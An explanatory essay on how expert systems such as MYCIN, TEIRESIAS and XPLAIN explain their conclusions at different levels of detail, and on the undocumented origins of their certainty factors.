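# Explaining expert-system conclusions at several levels and labelling probabilities that have no stated evidence

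## What an expert system is and where its numbers come from

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice on a specialised problem by combining knowledge from human experts with the facts of a particular case. Early examples from the 1970s helped physicians identify infections and geologists find mineral deposits. Knowledge in such fields is seldom certain, so many of these programs also store numbers for how strongly one fact supports another, and use them to rank the possible answers.

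People who have to rely on an expert system's advice have reason to want two things from it. The first is an explanation at the level of detail they need. A doctor in a hurry may want one sentence, while an engineer looking for a mistake may want every step. The second is a label on each number that has no recorded evidence. Some numbers come from published research or a count of past cases and others from an expert's judgment, but they all look the same on the screen. A labelled number may still be accurate, but the reader has no record to check it against.

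### Rules and chains of rules

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, the standard example of an expert system, during the 1970s to advise physicians on choosing antibiotics. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the developers divide an expert system into two main parts: the knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine, the general machinery that applies them to a case.

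Most of MYCIN's knowledge takes the form of production rules, which are conditional statements with a premise and an action. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a short one, Rule 009. In plain words: if the organism is gram-negative and is a coccus, conclude with strength .8 that it is *Neisseria*. (The gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into two groups, a coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.)

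MYCIN mostly applies its rules by backward chaining, working from a goal back to the data. To identify an organism, it checks the premises of each rule that concludes an identity. Rule 009, for example, requires a gram stain. If the program has no value for the stain, finding one becomes a new goal, and since no rule concludes a gram stain, the program prints a question for the physician. Other premises depend on further rules. One identity rule requires the organism's broader category, which a second rule concludes partly from whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Every chain ends at something a person types in. Forward chaining goes in the opposite direction, from known facts to whatever follows from them.

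### Certainty factors and probabilities

The .8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how strongly a premise supports a conclusion or, if negative, counts against it. When the premises are uncertain, the engine multiplies the certainty of the weakest one by the rule's factor. If a physician is only .5 sure that the organism is a coccus, the engine therefore assigns *Neisseria* a certainty of .4. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y(1 − X), so .8 and .5 give .9.

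The .8 is not a probability, although it looks like one. A small example with real probabilities makes the difference easier to see. It comes from *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991), which uses it for another purpose. A cold or an allergy attack can cause sneezing. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, represents this as a graph with three nodes and two arrows, one from "cold" to "sneezing" and one from "allergy" to "sneezing". The arrows may never form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

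In an invented example, one person in ten has a cold and, independently, one in ten has an allergy attack. These are prior probabilities, which hold before any evidence arrives. A cold alone causes sneezing with probability .8, as does an allergy attack alone. Both together cause it with probability .96, and the probability of sneezing with neither is 0. These four figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given another.

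Now somebody sneezes. A person with a cold sneezes with probability .816, once the chance of an allergy on top is in the sum, and a person without one with probability .08. The ratio of the two, 10.2, is the likelihood ratio of sneezing for a cold. Szolovits (1995), in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, gives the form of Bayes' rule that makes the next step short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

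The prior odds of a cold are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10.2 gives odds of about 1.13 to 1, a probability of .53. If we then learn that the person is having an allergy attack, sneezing is likely with or without a cold, so the likelihood ratio drops to .96/.8 = 1.2 and the probability of a cold falls to about .12. Henrion and colleagues point out that rules handle this last revision badly, because a rule carries support only from evidence to conclusion.

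A certainty factor, as Henrion and colleagues stress, originally stood for a change in belief and not for a level of belief. In the formal model that MYCIN's designers Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published in 1975, the factor for supporting evidence is the fraction of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence. A factor of .8 raises a prior of .5 to .9, and a prior of .1 to .82. So the .8 in Rule 009 does not mean that four in five gram-negative cocci are *Neisseria*. When the prior is close to zero, the factor and the probability are nearly equal, which is how the confusion arises. MYCIN stores no priors, and when it ranks infections by their certainty factors, it in effect treats them all as equally common. This can matter a good deal. Henrion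 and colleagues note that mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, yet the two can look similar in a lymph node biopsy.

In practice, the certainty factors reflected even more than the formula allows. MYCIN's developers admit in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that most of the factors mix probability with costs and benefits. Their rule for burned patients favours *Pseudomonas* over other organisms that can also infect burns, partly because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that the rule's writer had doubts about the rule. Shortliffe himself later turned to belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman argue that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors. But belief networks need numbers too, and even the three-node sneezing example takes six.

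### Five origins of a number

The best source for a rule's numbers is a published study. MYCIN has a rule that relates the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, and its factors come from published research on how often the disease occurs. A database of cases can also supply numbers. For example, a hospital could count how many gram-negative cocci in its laboratory records turned out to be *Neisseria*. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) lists databases, the literature and expert judgment as the sources of a network's probabilities.

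Expert judgment is the largest source of an expert system's numbers. Henrion and colleagues say that for many real problems, most or all of the probabilities have to come from experts, and that even where data exist, an expert must decide how well they fit the case at hand. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, likewise describes MYCIN's model as working from physicians' estimates. Sometimes an estimate is all that anyone could reasonably provide. Szolovits repeats an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a drunken neighbour reports hearing a burglar alarm. Nobody can model how drink and alarm bells interact, so one judges that the report is twice as likely if the alarm is sounding as if it is not, and uses a likelihood ratio of 2.

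Other numbers are conventions or defaults. MYCIN treats any finding with a certainty of .2 or less as unknown. The developers added this cutoff to spare the program long searches that could hardly affect the result, and they say it is not part of the theory. It still seems to have influenced the experts. Except where a conclusion is certain, the factors in MYCIN's rules cluster at .8 and .2. The developers suspect that experts used .8 for any strong association because it felt less binding than .9, and .2 for weak ones because of the cutoff. If they are right, the .8 in Rule 009 may mean little more than "strong". The program's English output is consistent with this, since it renders both .8 and .9 as "strongly suggestive evidence".

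The last source of the numbers is tuning. In February 1976 Victor Yu, the physician writing MYCIN's meningitis rules, was having trouble deciding what factors to assign. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a message in which his colleague Carli Scott says that Yu had adjusted the factors of various rules while looking for a scale that would work with the cutoff and the combining formula. Scott added that once Yu had the scale, he left the factors alone and dealt with wrong answers by looking for missing medical information. William Clancey, then a student on the project, saw a danger in tuning because a rule should be a piece of knowledge that stands by itself, and changing its factor to improve the program's behaviour makes it depend on all the other rules.

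A single number can have several of these origins at once. An expert may start from a half-remembered study, round to a customary value and adjust it after a bad test run, and none of this is visible in the final .8.

Arguably, the source of a number doesn't matter if a somewhat different number would lead to the same prescription, and MYCIN's developers have some evidence for this. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. With steps of .2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. With only 0, .5 and 1 available, the list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three. However, ten cases is a small sample, and the developers attributed the stability to a peculiarity of the field, where one drug often covers many organisms. A program that had to name a single disease would have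 less room for error.

### Why physicians wanted explanations

*An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, first appeared in 1981 and reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, 41 percent of the 149 who received the questionnaire. The physicians rated fifteen statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. The statement that a program should never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45.

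These physicians apparently cared more about seeing a program's reasons than about its never being wrong. The survey collected opinions, nearly half of them from people with no computing experience, and did not observe anyone accepting or refusing a program's advice. Lacave and Díez therefore overstate the result when they call the survey an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice they cannot understand. Teach and Shortliffe also caution that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationwide, since most of their respondents had academic ties.

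The fate of earlier programs offers some support for this. Henrion and colleagues report that one program averaged over 90 percent correct diagnoses of acute abdominal pain, against 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians, yet enthusiasm for programs of its kind faded. Accuracy was clearly not enough, but Henrion and colleagues suggest poor user interfaces and a bad fit with doctors' habits as possible reasons, so better explanations might not have prevented the decline. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a program should be able to give explanations and, preferably, adapt them to what the user already knows.

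None of the fifteen statements addressed where a program's numbers came from, but MYCIN's builders argued about a related question in their messages of 1976. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, worried that defining the certainty factors rigorously would invite disagreement, and that a doctor elsewhere might refuse to use MYCIN because its numbers differed from his own. Yu thought this was an advantage. If a physician on the East Coast had data against one of their factors, he replied, "then we had better know about it". Yu's argument is stronger, at least where patients' lives depend on the answer. But a critic with data needs to know what the number is based on, and a clear scale for assigning factors does not provide that.

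### Following the .8 to its end

Suppose that MYCIN has concluded *Neisseria* from Rule 009 and the physician wants to know why. The program has two commands, WHY and HOW, for tracing its reasoning. If the physician asks how it reached the identity, it shows the rule, with its two premises and its .8. If the physician then asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it shows the physician's own earlier answer. In a dialogue about a different organism, printed by Scott and colleagues, the program replies at this point with "You said so" and the number of the question. The explanation can reasonably stop there, because the physician knows where the fact came from and can have the laboratory repeat the stain.

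Rule 009 treats a gram-negative coccus as evidence of strength .8 but does not record why the figure is .8 and not .6 or .95. Inside the program, the rule's action is an instruction called CONCLUDE, and the template that Scott and colleagues give for it has five slots: the organism, the attribute, the value to conclude, the certainty of the premises and the certainty factor. The certainty factor in Rule 009 is entered as 800, on an internal scale that runs to 1000. There is no slot for a study, a count of cases or the name of the person who chose the number. If someone had derived the figure from listed evidence by a stated method, the physician could question that evidence.

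## Choosing how much of the reasoning to show

A physician can question the certainty factor of .8 in Rule 009 only if the explanation includes that rule. Including every rule is easy when the program has used one, but when it has used seven, a complete explanation is tedious and a shorter one omits some rules and their certainty factors.

### What a level of detail is

Suppose that rules r1 to rn link a chain of concepts c0 to cn. Choosing a level of detail means choosing which concepts to display. The two ends always appear, because the user asked about them. When the program skips a concept, it replaces the steps on either side with one broader statement, so "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" become "A leads to C". A chain of n rules has n − 1 concepts between its ends, and the program can show or skip each one, so there are 2^(n−1) possible explanations, or 64 for a chain of seven rules.

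All 64 versions of the explanation describe the same reasoning, with the same rules, conclusion and certainty. More detail therefore doesn't help a user who wants to know why a rule is true or why the program pursued one goal before another, because the chain of reasoning doesn't contain those answers.

Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, call explanations of a single rule micro-level and explanations of whole chains of rules macro-level. They found that most programs fix the level of detail in advance. Some let the user move a threshold, and only a few adjust the level automatically during a session.

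### WHY, HOW and the history tree

MYCIN mostly prints one rule at a time, and the user decides how many to ask for. It draws its explanations from a history tree that it builds during the consultation. Each node is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The node records whether the program asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule's premise raises a new goal, that goal sits one level below the goal the rule serves.

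WHY moves up this tree and HOW moves down. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by MYCIN's developers, the commands grew out of a debugging aid called RULE, which Shortliffe added to print the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that physicians could use an English version. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, renamed the command WHY and added the history tree and HOW.

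Scott and colleagues print a dialogue that uses both. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program first restates the question in full, because a bare "why" could mean several things. It then gives the goal one level up, finding the organism's category, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's premises are already met, since the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside the hospital, the rule gives evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and .1 that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

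The physician types WHY again. The program needs the category to find the identity, so it prints Rule 003, which connects the two with a factor of .9. Further WHY requests would lead to the top goal of the consultation, but the physician instead asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative. It replies that Rule 027 indicated this with strength .8. (In the version in Davis's chapter *Explanation* (1980), a second rule counts .2 against, and the program also prints the combined factor of .6.) The physician then asks HOW the program established that the organism is gram-negative, and it replies "You said so".

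The tree ends at "You said so." From "RULE027 indicated," the physician can still ask how the program used Rule 027, see its premises, and continue down the tree from there. The program cannot explain the .8 itself, because the smallest thing it can explain is the use of one rule.

When the program answers "You said so", it may be leaving out a step. Suppose the user has entered blood as the site of a culture, and a later rule mentions a site that is normally sterile. If the user asks how the program concluded that the site is normally sterile, "You said so" is not strictly true, because the user only said "blood". The inference is small, but the user may not know that the program made it. Davis therefore had the program add a list of the normally sterile sites to its reply.

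### Davis's conditions for a useful replay

Davis developed these facilities as part of TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN that also helps experts correct the rules. *Explanation* sets out the two assumptions behind them. The first is that a replay of what the program did can serve as an explanation if the level of detail is right. The second is that there is a framework in which the user can understand the steps, which for MYCIN is the tree of goals. Davis could not imagine what framework a program that computes probabilities with Bayes' theorem could offer a physician, though researchers have since built explanation methods for Bayesian networks.

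Davis gives three conditions for the right level of explanation, using a chess program as the example. The replay must be detailed enough for the user to understand each operation, and a program that explains a move by reporting that it "picked the best choice" fails this test. It must also be high-level enough for the operations to mean something in the subject at hand, which rules out a list of data transfers inside the machine. Finally, it must account for everything the program does. Davis admits that MYCIN sometimes fails the last condition, because its developers ordered the premises of some rules so that the program would look into certain matters first, and nothing in the system marks which rules these are.

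The design criteria, in order of priority, are accuracy, comprehensibility, and convenience and speed. Davis mentions the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive or hard to follow. For example, the first eight or nine questions of a consultation come from a start-up routine, although they look like all the others. A user who explores them with WHY and HOW can find operations that make little sense to a non-programmer, but TEIRESIAS shows them anyway. This order of priorities seems right for a tool that people also use to find errors, because a tidied-up account could send them to the wrong rule.

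Someone looking for an error may also need to see rules outside the chain, such as those that failed. In one demonstration, Davis removed a rule from MYCIN and ran a case. The program suggested *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert objected to the second. The rule behind it had a factor of .3 and applied only when the organism's category was unknown. When the expert asked HOW the program had established that the category was unknown, TEIRESIAS listed two rules that could have found the category but had failed. One required a hospital-acquired infection, which this patient didn't have, and the other required a case of meningitis in a very young infant. The expert could see from this that a rule was missing. TEIRESIAS normally leaves failed rules out of its answers because most users don't need them.

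### Measuring the size of a step

Some rules are hardly worth printing. MYCIN's Rule 140 states that if an organism is gram-positive and a rod, it belongs to the category of gram-positive rods, with a factor of 1.0. Davis wanted a measure of how far apart two goals are, so that one answer could pass over steps like this. He used the certainty factors that the rules already had:

distance across a rule = −log CF

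The distances add up along a chain of rules. A rule with a factor of 1 adds no distance, and smaller factors add more. The program scales the total distance from the current question to the top goal so that it equals 10. The user can then type a number after WHY to set how much of that distance the answer covers.

In Davis's example, the program has asked whether the culture contained a significant number of the organism. Three rules connect this question to the choice of treatment:

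- Rule 054 (.9): a significant number suggests that the organism is causing disease that needs treatment.
- Rule 021 (1.0): if so, the site of the culture is a site of infection.
- Rule 095 (.9): an infection at that site suggests that therapy should cover the Enterobacteriaceae.

With natural logarithms, the distances are .105, 0 and .105, for a total of .21. Davis puts the three rules at roughly two-fifths of the way to the top, so the whole distance must be about .53, and each .9 rule takes up about 2 of the 10 units. If the user types WHY 4, the program therefore covers all three rules in one sentence, explaining that it is asking about the number of organisms to determine which organisms the therapy should cover. A user who finds this too abrupt can type EXPLAIN to get every step, or EXPLAIN 2 to get steps about half as large.

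Adding the logarithms in these distances is equivalent to multiplying the factors, as MYCIN does along a chain. So if all the other premises are certain, the distance between two points in a chain measures how much certainty the program loses between them. Over the three rules here, certainty falls to .9 × 1 × .9 = .81 of its starting value.

But a loss of certainty is a poor guide to what a user needs to read. Davis concedes that the measure has no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it does not account for what the user knows. Two rules with the same factor have the same length even if the user knows one and not the other. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes rules with a factor of 1 as largely definitional, but Rule 162 has that factor and is not a definition.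 It concludes with certainty that therapy should cover *Bacteroides* when bacteria have entered the blood through the gut of a patient with weakened defences. Its length is zero, although a medical student would probably want to see it.

Davis thought of the number mainly as a way to ask for a bit more or a bit less of the reasoning. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, report that people seldom used the feature because they had to supply the number themselves. They would have preferred a program that could determine when a summary was appropriate.

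### Complexity, importance and expertise

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that chooses the level of detail using a rough model of the user. They describe it again in a later chapter, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. Each concept in the knowledge base has one number for complexity and another for importance, and each rule has a number for complexity. The system's builder sets these numbers by hand. A concept's complexity and importance can differ a lot. For example, biochemical detail is equally complex in hormone disorders and in glycogen storage diseases (inherited faults in how the body stores sugar), but it is important only for understanding the storage diseases.

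Users rate their own expertise, E, from 1 to 10. The program sets the detail level, D, to E + 2 and raises it by another 2 whenever the user asks for more detail. It always displays the two ends of a chain. It displays a concept in between if

E ≤ complexity ≤ D, or importance ≥ E + 2.

The program skips concepts below this range because the user presumably finds them obvious, and concepts above it because they are more complex than the user wants. The second condition keeps key ideas in the explanation regardless of their complexity.

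The published example is a chain of seven rules describing how overactive parathyroid glands (hyperparathyroidism) cause kidney stones. The glands' hormone raises the level of cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule, which activates the cells that break down bone (osteoclasts). This releases calcium into the blood (hypercalcemia), and the calcium then passes into the urine, where it can form stones. The last three columns of the table show which concepts appear in the program's answers.

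| Concept | Factor of the rule leading to it | Complexity | Importance | E = 3 | E = 3, more detail | E = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | (start) | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP | .9 | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
| Osteoclast activity | 1 | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | .9 | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Hypercalcemia | .6 | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
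| Raised urinary calcium | .9 | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based stones | .5 | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A relative novice, at E = 3, reads only that hypercalcemia causes kidney stones and that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia. If the novice asks for more detail, the range widens from 3–5 to 3–7, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium. A more expert user, at E = 6, also reads about osteoclast activity. Hypercalcemia is too simple for this user's range of 6–8, but the explanation still includes it because its importance, 8, is exactly two points above E.

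The same conditions give odder results at other settings. A user at E = 7 would not see hypercalcemia, and the explanation would jump from osteoclast activity to calcium in the urine. At E = 1, so many concepts pass the importance test that a complete beginner would see six of the eight. That is as many as the user at E = 6 would see, and twice as many as the user at E = 3. The results depend heavily on numbers that the builder picked, which have no more recorded evidence than the .8 in Rule 009. Wallis and Shortliffe hoped that later programs would derive complexity and importance from the network itself.

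A rule's complexity matters when both its concepts are simple but the link between them isn't. If the rule is too complex for the user, the program adds a short stored text about the mechanism. The prototype can also hold back the branches of an explanation. In another sample dialogue, the patient has raised blood calcium, possible cancer and a history of long bed rest. The program first names immobility and cancer as the two suggested causes, and traces the path from each only when the user asks for more detail.

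A program can give a short explanation without cutting steps from a longer one. Lacave and Díez describe ABEL, a program for disorders of the body's salt and acid balance, which offers explanations at five levels of detail. Its designers wrote out the causal relations separately for different levels. This takes more work than attaching two numbers to each concept, but it means someone has thought about how each level reads. The published case for the two-number method offers sample dialogues but no trial with physicians or students, so there is no evidence that it helped novices understand more.

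### When the omitted step is the weakest

The weakest rule in the kidney-stone chain, with a certainty factor of .5, leads from raised urinary calcium to calcium-based stones. No answer in the table shows this step separately or includes a certainty factor. The novice's statement that hypercalcemia causes kidney stones summarizes three rules with factors of .9, .5 and 1, whose product is .45. The other statement, that hyperparathyroidism causes hypercalcemia, summarizes four rules with a product of about .49.

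If the program is certain of the hyperparathyroidism and multiplies factors as MYCIN does, it would give kidney stones a certainty of only .22. One more rule with a factor of .9 in the chain would lower that below MYCIN's cutoff of .2. The novice could not guess how low the certainty is from the two confidently worded sentences on the screen.

The short answer is fine as an explanation of how hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones, which is what the user asked. It becomes misleading when the user takes it as a measure of how likely stones are, as a physician with a patient to treat may well do. The missing concepts are only part of the problem, because the answer at E = 6 includes three more concepts than the novice's and still has no certainty factors, so an expert could overestimate the risk in the same way.

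An obvious but partial remedy is to print the product of the factors with each bridging statement. MYCIN already did something similar in one answer about a finished consultation, which gave its conclusion of *Bacteroides* a cumulative factor of .7. From a printed .45, a novice could see that the link between hypercalcemia and stones is not strong, but not where the weakness lies, since seven or eight rules of .9 in a row would give much the same figure. The location of the weakness can affect what the physician does next. If a urine test showed raised calcium, for example, the first five rules of the chain would no longer matter, and the conclusion would depend on the .5 factor.

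It would be better to display the weakest step, regardless of its complexity, and to print its factor. Davis's measure partly does this, although he designed it for another purpose. Applied to the kidney-stone chain, it gives the .5 rule 4.6 of the 10 units, the .6 rule 3.4, and each .9 rule only .7. A user who moves in small steps will therefore tend to see the weak rules separately, and a plain WHY prints their factors. A user who types WHY 10 will still miss them. The prototype doesn't use the certainty factors to choose which concepts to display. A third condition could fix this by forcing the program to display both ends of any rule with a factor below, say, .6. In this chain, that would add two lines to the novice's explanation.

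The prototype flags uncertainty when it reasons backwards from an effect to a cause. In one dialogue, the user asks why bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus implies that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program's answer is that the breakdown almost certainly produces bilirubin, but the reverse inference is less certain. It then lists two other possible causes, both involving the mother's blood getting into the fluid. This is probably more useful to a novice than a number, because it explains why the step is weak. The kidney-stone rules run from cause to effect, so their explanations contain no such warning.

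No setting of expertise or detail can reveal a weakness caused by what that chain leaves out. Wallis and Shortliffe mention that they left out the hormone's effect on the kidneys to keep the example simple. The hormone makes the kidneys retain calcium, which works against a rise of calcium in the urine.

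## Showing the steps, the reasons behind them and the strategy

A physician who reads every rule in the kidney-stone chain still won't learn why its author thought that raised urinary calcium leads to stones. That would take a different kind of knowledge, so explanations also have levels according to the kind of knowledge they use. Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) illustrates three kinds with a program that diagnoses car trouble and has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die.

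A trace explanation lists the steps the program took. Here, the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and a rule connects spluttering with a clogged filter. A justification gives a reason to believe the rule, in this case that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. A strategic explanation gives the reason for the order of the steps. The program checked the fuel system first, out of three engine subsystems, because the symptoms suggested a fault there.

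Dividing a trace more finely never turns it into a justification, because a trace contains only what the program did. The smaller parts are smaller actions, such as looking up a symptom or comparing it with a premise. An engineer could follow them down to single machine instructions without finding any mention of petrol, because the program doesn't need to know about petrol to apply the rule. Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that people can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

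A justification can be short or long. The one for the fuel filter could include how an engine burns petrol, so a user may have to choose both the kind of explanation and the amount of detail.

### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

William Clancey noticed that the reasons behind MYCIN's rules were missing when he used the rules in GUIDON, his program for tutoring medical students. In theory, students would understand the rules because they came from human experts, and MYCIN could already explain how it used them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) reports that he was completely surprised by how little this helped students.

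One of his examples is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. None of this is in MYCIN. A user can get the program to print the rule and the patient's age, but no command leads to the teeth. Clancey fills in the missing steps like this:

tetracycline in a young child → deposits in growing bones → discoloured teeth → undesirable change to the body → don't prescribe tetracycline

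MYCIN doesn't need these steps, because they are the same for every child and only the age varies. Physicians often skip them too. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

Clancey observes that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification. A physician who knows that the drug harms the teeth might still prescribe it if no other drug would save the child, but someone who knows only the rule can't weigh that harm against the child's life.

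Deciding where a justification should stop is harder. Each step in the tetracycline chain could have its own justification, and Clancey notes that these justifications soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. In his view, an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already accept, such as that black teeth are undesirable. He therefore often explains a rule by making it more general. Under one MYCIN rule, a very low white blood cell count is evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. Clancey explains that a low count weakens the body's defences, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three, to cause infections.

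An explanation can be satisfying and still be wrong. Medical students have long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule.

### What Clancey would store beside a rule

Clancey's main example is Rule 543. It applies when a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It then suggests *E. coli* with a certainty factor of .4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with .2 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with .1. He proposes storing three kinds of knowledge with such a rule:

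- Support is the reason to believe it. Steroids impair the immune response, so the patient is more open to infection by Enterobacteriaceae that normally live in the body.
- Structure places its concepts in categories. Steroid use is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
- Strategy is the general plan that brings the rule into use. In this case, the plan is to look for facts about the patient that widen the range of possible causes.

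Clancey also wrote a program that produces simple justifications for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It relates the premises of each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explains that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weak. The explanation does not mention that the blood then carries the bacteria from the lungs to the membranes around the brain, so readers have to know this already.

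These additions explain the rules much better than they explain the rules' numbers. *E. coli* and *Klebsiella* both belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, so the argument about steroids applies equally to both and can't explain why one gets .4 and the other .2. The .8 in Rule 009 isn't explained either. Clancey would call this an identification rule, because it recognises an organism by its properties. Its justification, that *Neisseria* are gram-negative cocci, is a good reason to suspect them but not to choose .8 over .6.

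Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, suggest a simpler way to keep the reasons. They would replace "IF, THEN" rules with "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules and fill in the BECAUSE part from the first interviews with the expert, when experts tend to explain the most. They would also explain any confidence factor other than 1, since it represents somebody's judgment. But a written reason can go out of date. Swartout objects to stored explanatory text because a programmer can change the program and forget to update the text, or change the text and forget to update the program.

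### How XPLAIN derives a program from its reasons

Swartout worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommends doses of digitalis. This drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

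The program could not have given that answer, because it produced its explanations by translating its own code into English. If a user asked why it requested the patient's calcium level, it listed its top goal (beginning therapy), a step toward that goal (checking sensitivities), and its current step (checking the sensitivity due to calcium). It could also show that a calcium level above 10 set a reduction factor to 0.75. Some explanations included record-keeping steps, which Swartout thought would confuse a physician.

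His solution, XPLAIN, uses one program to write another and record how it did so. The first program, which Swartout calls the writer, draws on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes and effects. For example, high calcium, low potassium and high doses of digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles are general methods, each with a goal, a pattern of facts that must hold (the domain rationale) and a template for what to do.

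The writer then builds the new advisor as follows:

1. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a principle for that goal. The principle's rationale calls for a finding that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes.
3. It compares this pattern with the domain model. High calcium and low potassium both fit, because both can lead to ventricular fibrillation.
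4. It fills in the template once for each match. If the patient has low potassium, the advisor should reduce the dose of digitalis, and otherwise it should maintain the dose. The instruction for high calcium has the same form.
5. It treats the parts of these instructions, such as finding out whether potassium is low, as new goals. It keeps breaking goals down until only built-in operations remain.

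The writer also has to decide what the advisor does when a patient has both conditions. For digitalis, the advisor makes both reductions, one after the other.

The record of these steps is a tree of goals called the refinement structure. When the advisor requests the patient's potassium level and the user types "why", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and states the goal above that step, then the rationale with the matching facts filled in, and finally the completed template. The user reads that the system is anticipating toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, that this may cause fibrillation, and that the system therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity to potassium.

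The code and its justification come from the same facts and principles, so they can't become inconsistent, as code and stored text can. The principles also mark which steps are record-keeping, and XPLAIN leaves these out of explanations for physicians. Having to state a cause may improve the program's medical knowledge. The old advisor counted thyroid function and advanced age among the sensitivities to digitalis. Swartout came to think this was a mistake, because they mainly slow the drug's removal from the body and do not make the heart more sensitive to it.

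XPLAIN has some drawbacks. Getting a program to write another program is hard, and Swartout had originally planned to write the records by hand. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls its explanations excellent but thinks they suit the engineers who build a system better than its users. They also end at facts that somebody entered into the domain model, and they justify reducing the dose but not the size of the reduction. For example, a causal link from calcium to fibrillation does not explain why a reduction factor should be 0.75 and not 0.6.

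Justifying a number like this usually requires another type of reason. Chandrasekaran's *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (1990) lists four reasons for holding a piece of knowledge: an authority such as a textbook page, past cases, an inference that it would explain what people have observed, and a derivation from a deeper understanding of the subject. XPLAIN provides the last, but the justification for the size of a dose reduction depends more on past cases, or at least on a textbook that reports them.

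### Why one question comes before another

In a consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks in turn whether the patient has had neurosurgery, lives in a crowded place, drinks heavily, caught the infection in hospital, has lost the spleen and has burns. There is no plan behind this order, though a physician might look for one. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so a question often comes first because its rule has a lower number.

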